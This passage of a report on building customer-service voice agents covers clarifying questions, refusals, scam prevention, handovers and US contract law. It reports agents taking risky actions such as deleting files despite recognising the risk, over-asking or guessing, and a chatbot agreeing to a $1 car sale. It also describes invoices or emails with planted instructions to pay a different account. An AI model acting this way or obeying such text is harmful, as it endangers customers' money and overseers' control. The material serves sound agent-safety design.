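If the result is no match, the agent should use different wording: "The name on that account doesn't match Hartley Roofing Limited, so I haven't sent the payment. Please call the company on a number you had before you got this invoice, and check the account details." This version leaves out "send it" because a customer who has spent the last minute saying yes might say it out of habit.

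## Which question to ask when a request is ambiguous

When a customer with three savings accounts says "my savings account", the agent must settle on one of them before a confirmation can help. If it heard the words correctly, it can look for the answer itself, use a sensible default or ask the customer which account they mean.

### What can be missing or unclear

A request can leave out a parameter (a value the tool call needs), such as the account to take the money from. It can have an unclear referent, meaning that a phrase in it could refer to several things. The goal can be unclear, as in "Sort out my Friday flight". The customer's constraints can also conflict, as when they ask for a direct flight under $200 but the cheapest one costs $260.

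| What is unclear | Example | When no question is needed | Otherwise, ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parameter | "Move four hundred to savings", with no account to take it from | Only one account holds enough money | "From your current account or the joint one?" |
| A referent | "My savings account", when there are three | The customer named one earlier in the call | "Which one: holiday, house or emergency?" |
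| The goal | "Sort out my Friday flight" | Rarely | "Do you want to change it or cancel it?" |
| Conflicting constraints | A direct flight under $200, when none exists | The customer has said which matters more | "Direct is $260, and one stop is $180. Which would you prefer?" |

An agent usually discovers a conflict only after it has searched, so it can't ask all its questions at the start. It also has to state the trade-off when it asks, because a user asked "What's your budget?" would only repeat the $200 they already gave.

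In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) compared language models' explanations of why trivia questions were ambiguous with people's explanations. The models too often attributed the ambiguity to a name shared by several people or things, and too rarely to scope, meaning how much the question covers. A travel agent's software could make the same mistake with "Cancel my booking". If it found only one booking, it might treat the request as clear, although the customer could mean the return flight, one passenger or the whole trip.

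An agent can avoid many questions by looking up the answer. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) rates a question highly only if the conversation doesn't already contain the answer, the agent's tools can't retrieve it, the task needs it and the customer can supply it. Asking a customer to confirm which order they mean fails this test if they have only one.

A lookup can establish facts, but not what the customer wants. If the agent finds a larger size in stock, it still doesn't know whether the customer would like to exchange for it. Zhang and colleagues built a system that reviewed each question before the agent asked it. On shopping tasks, the review sometimes blocked a question about a preference because the product page listed the options. When they required a specific reason for every blocked question, task scores on three models rose by 5.2 points.

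A default is safe when the customer will notice a wrong guess in time and can easily correct it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that compares asking first with acting and then being corrected. When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, the assistant often calculated that a question would add nothing.

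*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people following someone else's instructions seldom asked about an ambiguous phrase. They tended to act and then ask whether they had done the right thing. Acting first would suit a restaurant's agent that assumes medium fries and shows them on the order screen, but not an agent that is about to cancel a bank card.

### How researchers began to rank questions

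In 2018 Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé published a method for choosing clarification questions about posts on technical help forums. They adapted the expected value of perfect information, a quantity from decision theory that measures how much a decision improves, on average, when the answer is known beforehand. For each candidate question, their model estimated which answers were likely and how much more useful the post would be with each answer added, then averaged these gains.

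When a request is ambiguous, the better questions have several plausible answers that would all help. If someone can't install a program on the Ubuntu operating system, asking which version they have is useful. Asking whether they have one particular version on one particular processor is less useful, because the answer will probably be no and the helper will have learned little.

Two datasets, Qulac (2019) and ClariQ (2020), extended work on this problem to web search. Su and Cardie describe how crowdworkers supplied clarifying questions and answers for search queries. Researchers used the datasets to train and compare systems. A wrong guess in search only gives the user a page of unhelpful results, but an agent that moves money also has to consider which mistakes are expensive.

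### Information gain and the cost of an error

Information gain is the amount by which a question is expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty. If the agent gives each possible meaning a probability p, its uncertainty in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

Suppose the agent gives the holiday account a probability of 0.5, and the house and emergency accounts 0.25 each. The holiday account contributes 0.5 × 1 bit to the entropy, and the other two contribute 0.25 × 2 bits each, for a total of 1.5 bits.

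If the agent asks "Is it the holiday account?", a yes identifies the account, while a no leaves two equally likely accounts, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Each answer has a 50% chance, so the question leaves 0.5 bits on average and removes 1 bit. Asking the customer to name the account removes all 1.5 bits.

Now suppose the customer also says "and cancel my card". They have two cards, and the agent is 90% sure which one they mean. Putting the money in the wrong savings account costs $2 to sort out, while cancelling the wrong card costs $100, because the customer can't pay for things until a new one arrives. (These costs are made up.)

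| Question | Information gain | Average loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| "Which savings account?" | 1.5 bits | $1.00 |
| "Is it the holiday account?" | 1 bit | $0.50 |
| "Is it the house account?" | 0.81 bits | $0.50 |
| "Which card?" | 0.47 bits | $10.00 |

If the agent didn't ask, it would choose the holiday account and be wrong half the time, for an average loss of $1. It would cancel the wrong card 10% of the time, for an average loss of $10. Asking about the card yields less than a third as much information as asking about the account, but prevents ten times the average loss.

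A question that gains more information is not always worth more money. Of the two yes-or-no questions about the account, the first gains more information, but each is worth 50 cents because the agent still has a 25% chance of choosing the wrong account after asking either one.

The $1.00 in the first row is the expected value of perfect information about the account, so no question about the account can be worth more. If a question costs more than $1 in people's time, the agent should choose the holiday account and tell the customer what it did.

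Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also object that information gain can favour a question irrelevant to the task. Like Dong and colleagues' method, their assistant scores a question by how much the answer would improve the result. On a household planning task, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to clarify, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored around six points higher than a version that always asked.

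*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) calculates a question's value instead of estimating it. An optimisation program can solve the paper's test problems exactly, so it can calculate how much each missing fact could change the best decision. A bank can't do this for a live call, but it could use such problems to compare agents before choosing one.

Estimates of a question's value can still be wrong. Dong and colleagues' method did badly when the penalty for asking was high. In a guessing game with the highest penalty they tried, it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored zero. With accurate estimates, the method should do at least as well on average as never asking, so its estimates of what questions would reveal were probably too high.

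### Training a model to ask informative questions

Information gain is still useful for training, because a researcher who knows what the customer wants can measure it. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, the "clarifier", to ask questions on an agent's behalf. After each tool call, the clarifier reads the conversation and either asks the customer a question or lets the agent continue.

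During training, the researchers rewarded the clarifier according to how much each answer increased the probability it gave to the customer's true goal, measured as the average log-probability of the words describing that goal. Asking nothing earned zero, and a distracting question could earn a negative reward. The simulated customer revealed details only in response to specific, relevant questions, because volunteering everything would have made vague questions look good.

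The training data came from 500 retail conversations in τ-bench, with the customers' requests made vague. The clarifier was then tested on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table gives results with Qwen3-8B as the agent.

| Clarifier | Retail success | Airline success | Times used per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on another model's ratings of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
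| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

Training on information gain reduced the number of questions from 4.2 to 1.3 and raised success. This suggests that many of the earlier questions were needless, though nobody counted how many of the remaining ones were.

Adding the trained clarifier to five agents raised their average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%. The gain was 5.4 points on airline tasks and 1.4 points on retail tasks. That is about three more airline tasks and one or two more retail tasks per agent, so chance may explain part of the gain.

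Qwen3-8B completed only 18% of the tasks even when given the full request at the start, so missing information was not the agents' main problem. Stronger agents benefited more from the clarifier, perhaps because they could make better use of the answers.

The clarifier runs only after a tool call has returned a result, which is fine for a lookup but too late for a transfer. It would also need to run before every commit action for a business to rely on this design.

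### Deciding whether the request is the problem

An agent can't decide whether to ask a question from a single confidence score. Its confidence in a response to "Find me a shirt" might be low because the customer hasn't given a size, or because the shop sells hundreds of similar shirts. Asking for the size helps in the first case, but the second may only need a more careful search.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) uses a prompt to separate uncertainty about the request from confidence in the action. At each step, the model first rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing), then chooses an action and rates its confidence in it. If the first rating is 0.5 or higher, the model must ask for clarification.

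Matsnev compared this with two prompts that each produce only one confidence score. One of them also keeps past scores in the model's memory. Five models attempted simulated shopping and household tasks, and he had made about half of the tasks vague by removing details. On the household tasks, the models responded with a question to 70% of the vague requests on average, up from 34% with the simpler of the two prompts.

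Their questions weren't better targeted on the household tasks, though. About 71% of the tasks on which the models asked were actually vague, compared with 73% before, and because the models asked much more often, they also asked more needless questions. On the shopping tasks, the share that were actually vague improved from 26% to 45%, but a model that asked at random would have scored about 50%.

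The method also did not raise task success, which fell from an average of 28.6% to 27.0% across all the tests. Matsnev found that models devoted much of their reasoning to whether the request was vague and little to the task. A business could avoid this by having a separate model judge the request, though this would add some delay.

*GIST-CMTF* (Suresh Babu and Shukla, 2026) leaves less of the decision to the agent's model. It describes each tool by its preconditions (what must be true before the agent can use it) and its effects. Asking the customer is one of the tools. Its precondition might be that the goal is ambiguous, and its effect that the goal is known. A request such as "Take care of this email" could mean replying, archiving or deleting, so the software offers the model only the tool for asking, and the model can't delete the email.

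The software asks a question when its best guess about the user's goal has a low probability or the second-best guess is almost as probable. It can also take into account missing details, vague verbs such as "handle", and whether the next step is a commit action.

The researchers tested seven models on 120 made-up office tasks. In the baseline, the software always accepted the most likely goal, and the agent pursued the wrong goal in 19.4% of runs. With clarification, that rate fell to 2.5%, and success rose from 80.1% to 97.0%.

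However, the agent also asked needless questions in 5.6% of all runs, up from none. The rate was 16.8% in runs where the customer had stated the goal clearly. A simpler method that matched the request to the most similar goal completed 98.9% of these clear requests, compared with the agent's 94.6%.

The baseline also makes the problem look worse than it might be. Agents that could see all 32 tools never carried out a wrong goal, although they often failed in other ways. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 97.5% of the tasks when it could see every tool and 100% with the new method, while Nova 2 Lite rose from 26% to 89%. The method therefore seems most useful with weaker models, at least on tasks this simple.

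### Asking in the way a customer prefers

When an agent needs several details, some customers would rather fill in a form than discuss each one. In *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared agents that could ask in writing, show a form, or do either. They used language models to simulate four types of user who differed in how they preferred to be asked.

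Written questions led to more completed tasks than forms in 9 of 14 combinations of test, agent and simulated user, but forms fitted the users' stated preferences best in 10 of the 14. A form makes it easy to choose between known options but hard to follow up an unexpected answer.

The researchers then had a language model revise the agent's instructions about when to use each format. In each round, the model read recent conversations and their scores and proposed changes. Their program kept a revision as the new best only if the agent completed more tasks with it, first on the same batch and then on a separate set.

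The revised instructions had the highest task success, or tied for it, in all nine combinations tested, but the gains in customer service were small. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the revised instructions beat the best fixed approach by at most 2.5 percentage points, and in one combination they matched it.

The revisions aimed to increase task success, not to remove needless questions. A separate score rewards the agent for asking fewer questions and drawing out less sensitive information. This score improved in six of the nine combinations, but in one customer-service combination, both it and the fit with users' preferences got worse while task success rose. A business that wants its agent to respect how customers like to be asked should therefore make that one of the criteria for accepting a change.

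### Why agents guess, and why they ask too much

A common explanation for why models guess is that training rewards them for finishing tasks. *When and What to Ask* (2026) points out that most tests and training methods present a complete question and judge only the final answer. Such training doesn't teach a model to ask clarifying questions, because it never rewards them.

Su and Cardie favour a similar explanation. They tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 trivia questions. When they asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. But when the models simply had to answer, none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

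This shows a gap between what the models could recognise and what they did, but it doesn't show that rewards caused the gap. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of their apparent skill at spotting ambiguity was a tendency to say "ambiguous". They were answering trivia questions, where a guess does little harm, and they are well behind current models.

Later training experiments offer some support, since different rewards changed how models ask. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewarded a model only for the quality of its clarification, and the model completed more tasks in shorter conversations. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a small model that matched GPT-5's results on software tasks while asking 41% fewer questions.

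Rewarding an agent for finished tasks is a problem when every request in training is complete or nobody can reply. If the training instead includes vague requests, a customer who can answer and a penalty for the wrong result, guessing will often lose the reward.

Agents can also ask too much when told to clarify. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models prompted to clarify either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to obtain the missing information. They therefore trained a model with two rewards, one for asking at the right time and one for asking a useful question.

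Some models can ask too many questions while others ask too few. *LHAW* (2026) tests agents on long tasks with details removed and uses a language model to review the questions they ask. The reviewer judged that GPT-5.2 had asked too much in 38% of the runs that contained questions, and that Gemini models had asked too little in 31%. An instruction to "ask more" would therefore help the Gemini models but make GPT-5.2 worse.

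Zhang and colleagues measured the trade-off more directly, with eight models handling simulated shopping, retail, airline and telecoms requests. They gave each optional question a penalty of 1 to 3 units, which was higher if the question was hard to read or if the agent could have avoided it, as judged by another language model. Confirmations and identity checks that the domain policy required carried no penalty.

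The penalty for avoidable questions matches what people find tiring. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they saw a difference, they chose the conversation whose questions were less worthwhile as the more tiring one 74% of the time. Question length predicted their choice only 57% of the time, not much better than chance.

Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the cost by only 16%. A fixed limit on the number of questions reduced it much more, but also stopped agents from asking some useful questions.

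| Limit on optional questions | Reduction in cost to the customer | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| One | 73% | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 80% |

Reviewing each question against a record of what the customer had already said reduced the cost by about another 13%. The review removed 20% of the least worthwhile questions and only 5% of the best. Without that record, it removed good and bad questions alike. Of these methods, this one provides the clearest evidence of reducing needless questions, though task scores fell slightly because the agents asked less overall.

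The researchers also tried a filter that compared a question's estimated information gain with a cost threshold. It didn't reduce the cost, and the questions became less worthwhile. The filter estimated how much the agent would learn about the customer's needs, not how much the answer would improve the result, so this finding doesn't refute Dong and colleagues' approach.

The choice of model made a larger difference. On telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points compared with not asking, while GPT-6-Astra asked only 1.6 and gained 31.9 points. But even with no limit, the agents obtained only 31% of the details that shoppers had kept back, so they failed to ask many useful questions while asking needless ones.

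A limit on questions also needs an exception for cases where a mistake would be serious. In these tests, an agent that had used up its questions acted on the information it had. That is reasonable when the remaining doubt is about the colour of a shirt. But if it is still unclear which card a bank's agent should cancel, the agent should ask again or pass the customer to an employee.

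## When to refuse and when to hand over to a person

An agent should sometimes refuse a request it understands perfectly. The domain policy may forbid the action, the speaker may not have shown authority over the account, the request may be too implausible to accept without checking, or someone may be deceiving the customer. Each of these grounds calls for different evidence. For example, a correct password helps show that a caller has authority over the account, but it doesn't rule out fraud, because a customer who is being deceived also knows the password.

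| Ground for refusal | Evidence that helps | Evidence that doesn't | Hard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy forbids it | The written rule, and records showing whether an exception applies | How strongly the customer insists | A passenger who demands an exception |
| No authority shown | A registered permission, or the account holder's approval | Knowing the holder's birthday and address | A carer phoning for a parent |
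| Implausible request | Usual order sizes, what the kitchen can make, a deposit | A confident "yes" | A real catering order for 200 tacos |
| Probable deception | The recipient's account, past payments, how the request began | A correct password and a "yes" to every confirmation | A customer whom a fraudster is coaching |

### Tacos, carers and exceptions

An order for 200 tacos could be a mishearing, a prank or lunch for an office. The agent should first confirm the number, because the recogniser may have turned "two" into "two hundred". A "yes" makes a mishearing unlikely but hardly affects the chance of a prank, because a prankster would also say yes. The next check should be something a real customer can easily do but that would cost a prankster money, such as paying in advance.

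An order of the same size can be plausible in one setting and not in another. The agent can probably accept it if it arrives through the app on Tuesday for Friday's lunch. If it comes through a drive-through loudspeaker with six cars waiting, the agent should call an employee, who can check the stock and the queue. The order for 18,000 cups of water needed no such judgement because no restaurant could have filled it.

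Suppose a carer phones a bank because her father has lost his card. She knows his date of birth, his address and his first school. A relative who was stealing from him would know these things too, so the agent shouldn't let her move money or hear his balance. It can still record her report and explain how to replace a card, and the bank can then ring the father on the number it already holds.

Freezing the card is a harder choice. A freeze protects the cardholder if a thief has the card, and the bank can lift it easily. But if the caller is lying or mistaken, the freeze needlessly leaves the cardholder unable to pay. A short freeze followed by an immediate call to the cardholder limits both risks.

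The airline passenger with the unchangeable ticket may say that her mother is dying, that an employee promised her a change, and that she will complain. The agent should separate new facts from pressure. If the fare rules make an exception for a dying relative, it should ask for whatever proof they require, and it can look for the promise in the call notes. The threat to complain doesn't change the rule. The agent should transfer her if a supervisor may make exceptions, and otherwise tell her that nobody can and offer what the rules allow.

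### Why a coached customer says yes

Suppose a fraudster calls a man, claims to work in his bank's fraud department, and tells him to move £8,000 to a "safe account" before criminals take it. The man contacts the bank's voice agent while the fraudster listens on another phone. This is authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim approves the payment.

As with the forged invoice, confirming the details can't expose the fraud, because the mistake is in what he believes about the recipient. Asking "Are you sure?" tests his confidence in that belief, and the fraudster has spent an hour building that confidence.

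Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Mental States*, interviewed 17 people in China, aged 18 to 25, who had lost money to online scams. Nine had seen a warning from the payment platform as they paid, and six had skipped it. Victims took the warnings for general notices or a fault in the software. Two asked the scammer why the warning had appeared.

Financial institutions described the same problem to the US Government Accountability Office for its 2024 report *Payment Scams*. They said that customers often ignore warnings until it is too late (ABA Banking Journal, 2024) and that some victims are unwilling to believe that anyone is deceiving them.

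Time pressure makes this worse. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) found that it was the clearest signal associated with paying, although the study relied on victims' own accounts. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025) adds that by the time people reach the payment screen, they may already feel committed and want to finish.

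The agent can ask an open question, such as "How did you get these account details?", which is harder to answer without thinking than a yes-or-no question. But a fraudster can give the customer a cover story, so a calm answer doesn't show that the payment is safe. Better evidence comes from outside the conversation: whether the payee is new, how the amount compares with past payments, and whether other banks have linked the receiving account to fraud.

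### What warnings and delays achieve

Specific warnings work better than general ones, but they also stop more genuine payments. Wen and colleagues tested two new warnings for two months on Alipay, the Chinese payment platform. When a payment looked risky, Alipay showed randomly chosen users a new warning and everyone else the existing "Beware of Fraud" notice.

| Warning | Frauds that still went through, per 10,000 warnings | Genuine payments interrupted, per 10,000 |
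|---|---|---|
| Existing notice | 24 | 542 |
| "Highly likely to be deceptive", with a note on fake identities | 13 | 964 |
| "You may be scammed", with named tricks and advice to verify the order | 17 | 914 |

The paper reports the fraud rates without units, but its significance tests make sense only if the rates are percentages. The first new warning therefore cut fraud by about 46% and interrupted about 38 extra genuine payments for each fraud it prevented. If we assume each interruption costs £2 in time and annoyance, preventing one fraud costs about £77. That is worthwhile when the average loss is thousands of pounds, but not for a scam over a £30 pair of shoes.

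Giving people easy ways to stop or delay a payment, or to call their bank, may matter more than how a warning is worded. In *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) had UK adults make three payments, one of them fraudulent, in a simulated banking app: a kitchen fitter's invoice, a laptop from an online seller and an overdue tax bill. Messages about the money people could lose reduced fraudulent payments by 18%, but the effect had faded by the third payment. When the app showed warnings only on risky payments and added prominent buttons to cancel, postpone or call the bank, fraudulent payments fell by 81%.

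The effect is probably smaller in real use, because nobody was urging the participants to hurry, a third of their payments were fraudulent, and for some participants the app never misjudged which payments were risky. But the idea is easy to apply to a voice agent, which could say, "I can cancel this, hold it until tomorrow or put you through to our fraud team."

A voice agent also has to speak its warnings. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) tested spoken warnings on simulated scam calls, but only up to the point where the caller asks people to press 1, so the results can't show whether a spoken warning would stop someone a fraudster has already persuaded.

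Banks sometimes report the value of abandoned payments as a measure of success. National Australia Bank's *Scam warnings drive almost $50million in abandoned payments* (2025) reports that customers dropped A$48.5 million of payments in two months after an alert. This total includes both prevented scams and genuine payments that the alert scared people out of making.

A delay gives the customer time away from the fraudster and the bank time to investigate. It seems best suited to scams that depend on panic, such as the "safe account" story. Someone who has believed in a fake investment for six months will probably still believe in it after a day's delay. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* calls for randomised experiments on cooling-off periods.

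The best recent evidence on real payments comes from the UK, where firms have had to refund most victims of domestic scams since October 2024. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) found that the monthly value of scams sent through the country's main instant-payment system was about 21% lower in the year after the refund requirement began than in 2023. During that year, banks also added payment holds, better monitoring and specialist teams that talk to customers, which staff call "breaking the spell". The evaluation couldn't separate the effects of these measures or rule out other causes.

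Some of the fraud may have moved to payments sent abroad, which the refund rule doesn't cover. Scam losses on those payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025.

The industry's figures seem to conflict with the 21% fall, which may be because the two sources date scams differently. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the payment was made. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) puts losses from authorised fraud in 2025 at £576.4 million over 248,070 cases, or about £2,300 each, as Tennant reports in *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report*. Many of those claims concern older payments, because victims of investment scams can take more than a year to notice. Such delays also affect the 21% figure, which leaves out scams that victims took more than six months to report.

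The refund rule also shows how banks respond when they have to bear their customers' losses. By March 2026, firms had returned 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). One firm that had not belonged to the voluntary refund scheme said the rule was the main reason for its new controls, which included holding risky payments. Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

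### Cloned voices

Some banks identify callers by comparing their speech with a stored voiceprint. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested a leading model that does this. The model wrongly accepted other human speakers only 0.01% of the time, but it often accepted cloned voices from all three cloning systems in the study. It measures how similar two voices are, and cloning systems are designed to produce a similar voice.

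Transferring the call to an employee doesn't solve this, because employees can't reliably detect cloned voices either. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners mistook a clone for the real person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was artificial, they recognised AI-generated ones only about 60% of the time. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that clones sounded realistic, though not more human than real people.

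How often criminals use synthetic voices is harder to determine. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that synthetic-voice attacks on financial institutions rose about twentyfold in 2024 and that about one in 750 banking calls raised suspicion of fraud, but these counts depend on what the detection software flags.

When fraud is this rare, even a good detector will mostly flag genuine callers. Suppose 100 of 75,000 calls are fraudulent, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 1% of genuine calls. It will flag 749 genuine callers, about seven of every eight people flagged. A flag is therefore a reason to ask for other proof of identity, but weak grounds for refusal alone.

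American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes banks combining voice with a PIN or a security question. Approval in the bank's app is probably stronger, since a criminal may have obtained the PIN along with the voice recording. These measures don't protect the man with the £8,000, because he is the real account holder and will pass every identity check.

### Recognising a risk and taking it anyway

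An agent may have all the evidence it needs to refuse an action and still take it. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 328 records of agents taking risky actions with simulated tools, such as deleting files without checking whether they mattered. They used each record to test models in three ways.

First, the researchers described the situation and the action in general terms and asked whether the action was risky. Every model answered yes in more than 98% of cases. Next, they showed the models the full record, with the user's request and each tool call, and asked the same question. The models identified the risk 78% of the time on average. Finally, they put each model in the agent's place just before the risky step and let it continue. The models acted completely safely only 13% of the time.

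The recognition scores probably overstate how well the models recognise risk, because every case was risky and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The 13% isn't a rate for ordinary work, because the researchers chose situations in which agents had already gone wrong. But the same models faced the same situations in all three tests, so the gap between recognising a risk and acting on it is real. The gap was no smaller in the more capable models of the time, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Much stronger models have since replaced them.

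The researchers then tried two remedies. The table shows how often agents acted safely in the final test.

| Model | No safety instructions | Safety instructions added | Separate verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18% | 55% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 54% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16% | 69% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 17% | 45% |

The verifier was the same model in a different role. Before each action, it read a general description of the agent's planned action and rejected it if it found a risk. This suggests a business shouldn't let the agent that completes a customer's task also decide whether the task is safe. These pass rates don't measure how many harmless actions a verifier would block, and even in the best result, the agent failed in a fifth of the dangerous situations.

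An invoice, email or web page that the agent reads can also contain instructions, such as to pay a different account. The model receives the document and the customer's request as one stream of text, and may treat both as orders. A document has no authority over anyone's account, so the agent should use it only as information. A model won't always follow that rule, so the surrounding software has to restrict what the agent can do after reading such text.

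### Limits outside the model

A limit in the ordering or payment software still works when a customer persuades the model to break it. It also applies the same way every time, and a business can test it before any customer calls. Permissions are the simplest kind of limit. For example, the chatbot that agreed to sell a car for $1 could not complete the sale because it had no tool for doing so. Quantity caps and transfer limits restrict agents that need some power to act.

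A limit doesn't work if it is set on the wrong quantity. A cap on total price would allow an order for 18,000 cups of water, because the water is free. A cap of 50 items would block that order, but it would also block the order for 200 tacos. A limit on transfer size misses small scams. Frontier Economics found that the number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly because of lower-value payments.

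Broad limits also affect people who have done nothing unusual. One payment firm told the evaluators that it had long resisted "blunt restrictions on specific payment types", but eventually capped payments to cryptocurrency companies and to recipients abroad. Another firm made customers use a card reader when they first paid a merchant through a linked service, and the share who completed such payments then fell by about ten percentage points. The evaluators heard this from a single company with an interest in easier payments.

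Two limits on order size work better than one. The agent hands orders above the lower limit to an employee and refuses orders above the higher limit, which no employee would approve. A restaurant can set the lower limit from its own records. If it takes 10,000 orders a month and hands over the largest 0.1%, that adds ten handovers a month, which most managers would accept. The limit can be higher for orders placed days ahead.

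### When the refusal is wrong

Nobody knows how often banks stop genuine payments. Frontier Economics asked UK firms about this, but the firms supplied no comparable figures on how many payments they hold or how many of those are legitimate. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". The financial ombudsman receives relatively few complaints about delays, but its count doesn't include customers who give up or pay another way.

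Stopping a genuine payment harms some customers more than others. A delayed transfer between friends is a nuisance, but a business that can't pay its staff on time may lose some of them. One consumer organisation described a scam victim who could barely leave home and relied on online banking, so a frozen account cut her off from her money. One firm said it concentrates its checks on people who are less confident with technology and on elderly customers with large balances. These customers may well be at the greatest risk, but the extra checks will also stop more of their genuine payments. Carers, and callers whose accents the agent mishears, face a similar burden at the identity check.

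In a good refusal, the agent tells the customer what has not happened, gives as much of the reason as the business can share, and offers a next step that could work. For the man with the £8,000, the agent could say, "I haven't sent this payment, and the money is still in your account. Our bank never asks anyone to move money to keep it safe. I'd like you to speak to our fraud team now."

The agent shouldn't list the signals that made it suspicious, since a fraudster may be listening and could use them to prepare the next attempt. It shouldn't invent a technical fault, because the customer will try again. It also shouldn't accuse anyone. It can say, "I can't discuss this account until your father gives permission, but I can arrange for us to call him at three." This gives an honest carer a way forward without revealing anything about the account to a dishonest one.

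The taco customer also needs a next step, so that they can still place the large order. The agent could say, "I can take up to 50 here, and the manager can arrange 200 for this afternoon if you pay first."

### Handing over to someone who can decide

The agent should hand over when a person could reach a decision that the agent can't, for example by checking a carer's papers, using a supervisor's discretion or talking to someone who may be a fraud victim. It should also hand over after two failed attempts to correct a misunderstanding, and when the customer asks for a person, which the law sometimes requires. It shouldn't hand over just because it is uncertain if one more question to the customer would settle the matter.

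The employee needs to know what the customer wants, what the agent has already done, and what is still pending. For the £8,000 payment, the note could read: "The customer asked to send £8,000 to a new payee and approved the payment in the app. It has not been sent and is on hold until 5 pm. He says the bank phoned him this morning about criminals in his account. He may be on another call. I have told him the payment is on hold."

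This note gives the evidence instead of a label such as "scam victim", so the employee can disagree with the agent. It also records how the customer proved his identity, because "verified" could mean anything from approval in the app to a matching voice. If the agent only matched the voice, the employee should ask for more proof. The customer's own words should come with the note, because a summary repeats whatever the agent misunderstood. For example, an employee who read only the pizzeria agent's summary would have made two pizzas.

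Handovers also need enough staff. Suppose a bank's agent takes 10,000 calls a day and hands over 5% of them, and each handover takes an employee 12 minutes. That is 100 hours of work, or about 13 people on eight-hour shifts. If the bank makes the agent more cautious and the share rises to 8%, it needs 20 people. With only 13, the queue will grow all day, and employees will start approving requests just to shorten it. A bank should therefore set its handover thresholds and staffing together.

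When nobody is free to take over, the agent should leave things in the state that does least harm and tell the customer when to expect a person. A suspicious payment should stay on hold until someone has reviewed it, even if a timer runs out first. The queue should put urgent cases first, so that a payroll due at noon doesn't wait behind a question about a sofa. A drive-through can't keep cars waiting for long, so the agent there should take the part of the order it can and ask the customer to park.

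Handing a customer over to an employee who lacks the authority to decide the case helps little, so the agent needs to know which team can decide what. Employees also need the power to refuse a payment. US banks told the Government Accountability Office that they may hesitate to block a payment for fear of losing the customer. Persuading a victim to reconsider takes time, and an employee whose manager judges them on short calls has a reason to release the payment. Banks should exempt these calls from call-length targets.

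## What the law requires before an order or payment binds

The law requires some checks. In the US and the EU, a business that gives customers no chance to catch a mistake may be unable to enforce the sale. Most of these rules predate current voice agents and assume the customer is looking at a screen.

### Undoing an order under US law

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted, with some variations. Under section 10, a person who makes an error while dealing with a business's automated agent can cancel the resulting transaction if the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. Under California's version, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), the customer must also promptly report the error and say that they didn't intend the transaction. They must take reasonable steps to return the goods,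 or destroy them if the business asks, and must not have used or benefited from them. A contract can't remove this right.

Suppose a customer in a text chat types 1,000 printer cartridges, meaning 100, and the agent charges their card at once. The customer can cancel by reporting the mistake quickly and sending the boxes back unopened. If the agent had first asked, "That's 1,000 cartridges for $30,000. Shall I order them?" and the customer had said yes, the customer would not have this right. The drafters wanted to give businesses a reason to build in safeguards such as a confirmation screen.

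However, this right covers the customer's errors, not the agent's. If a customer says "fifteen" and the speech recogniser returns "fifty", that is what the drafters called a system error, which they left mostly to the parties' contract and the general law of mistake. The customer still has a good argument, since they never asked for fifty, but the outcome is less predictable. Many of the drive-through errors were probably system errors.

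The case is harder if the agent reads back "fifty" and the customer absent-mindedly says yes. The customer has made an error too, but the agent gave them a chance to correct it. A court might still ask whether that chance was real. The pizzeria's assistant, which kept insisting on two pizzas after several corrections, doesn't seem to have offered a real chance.

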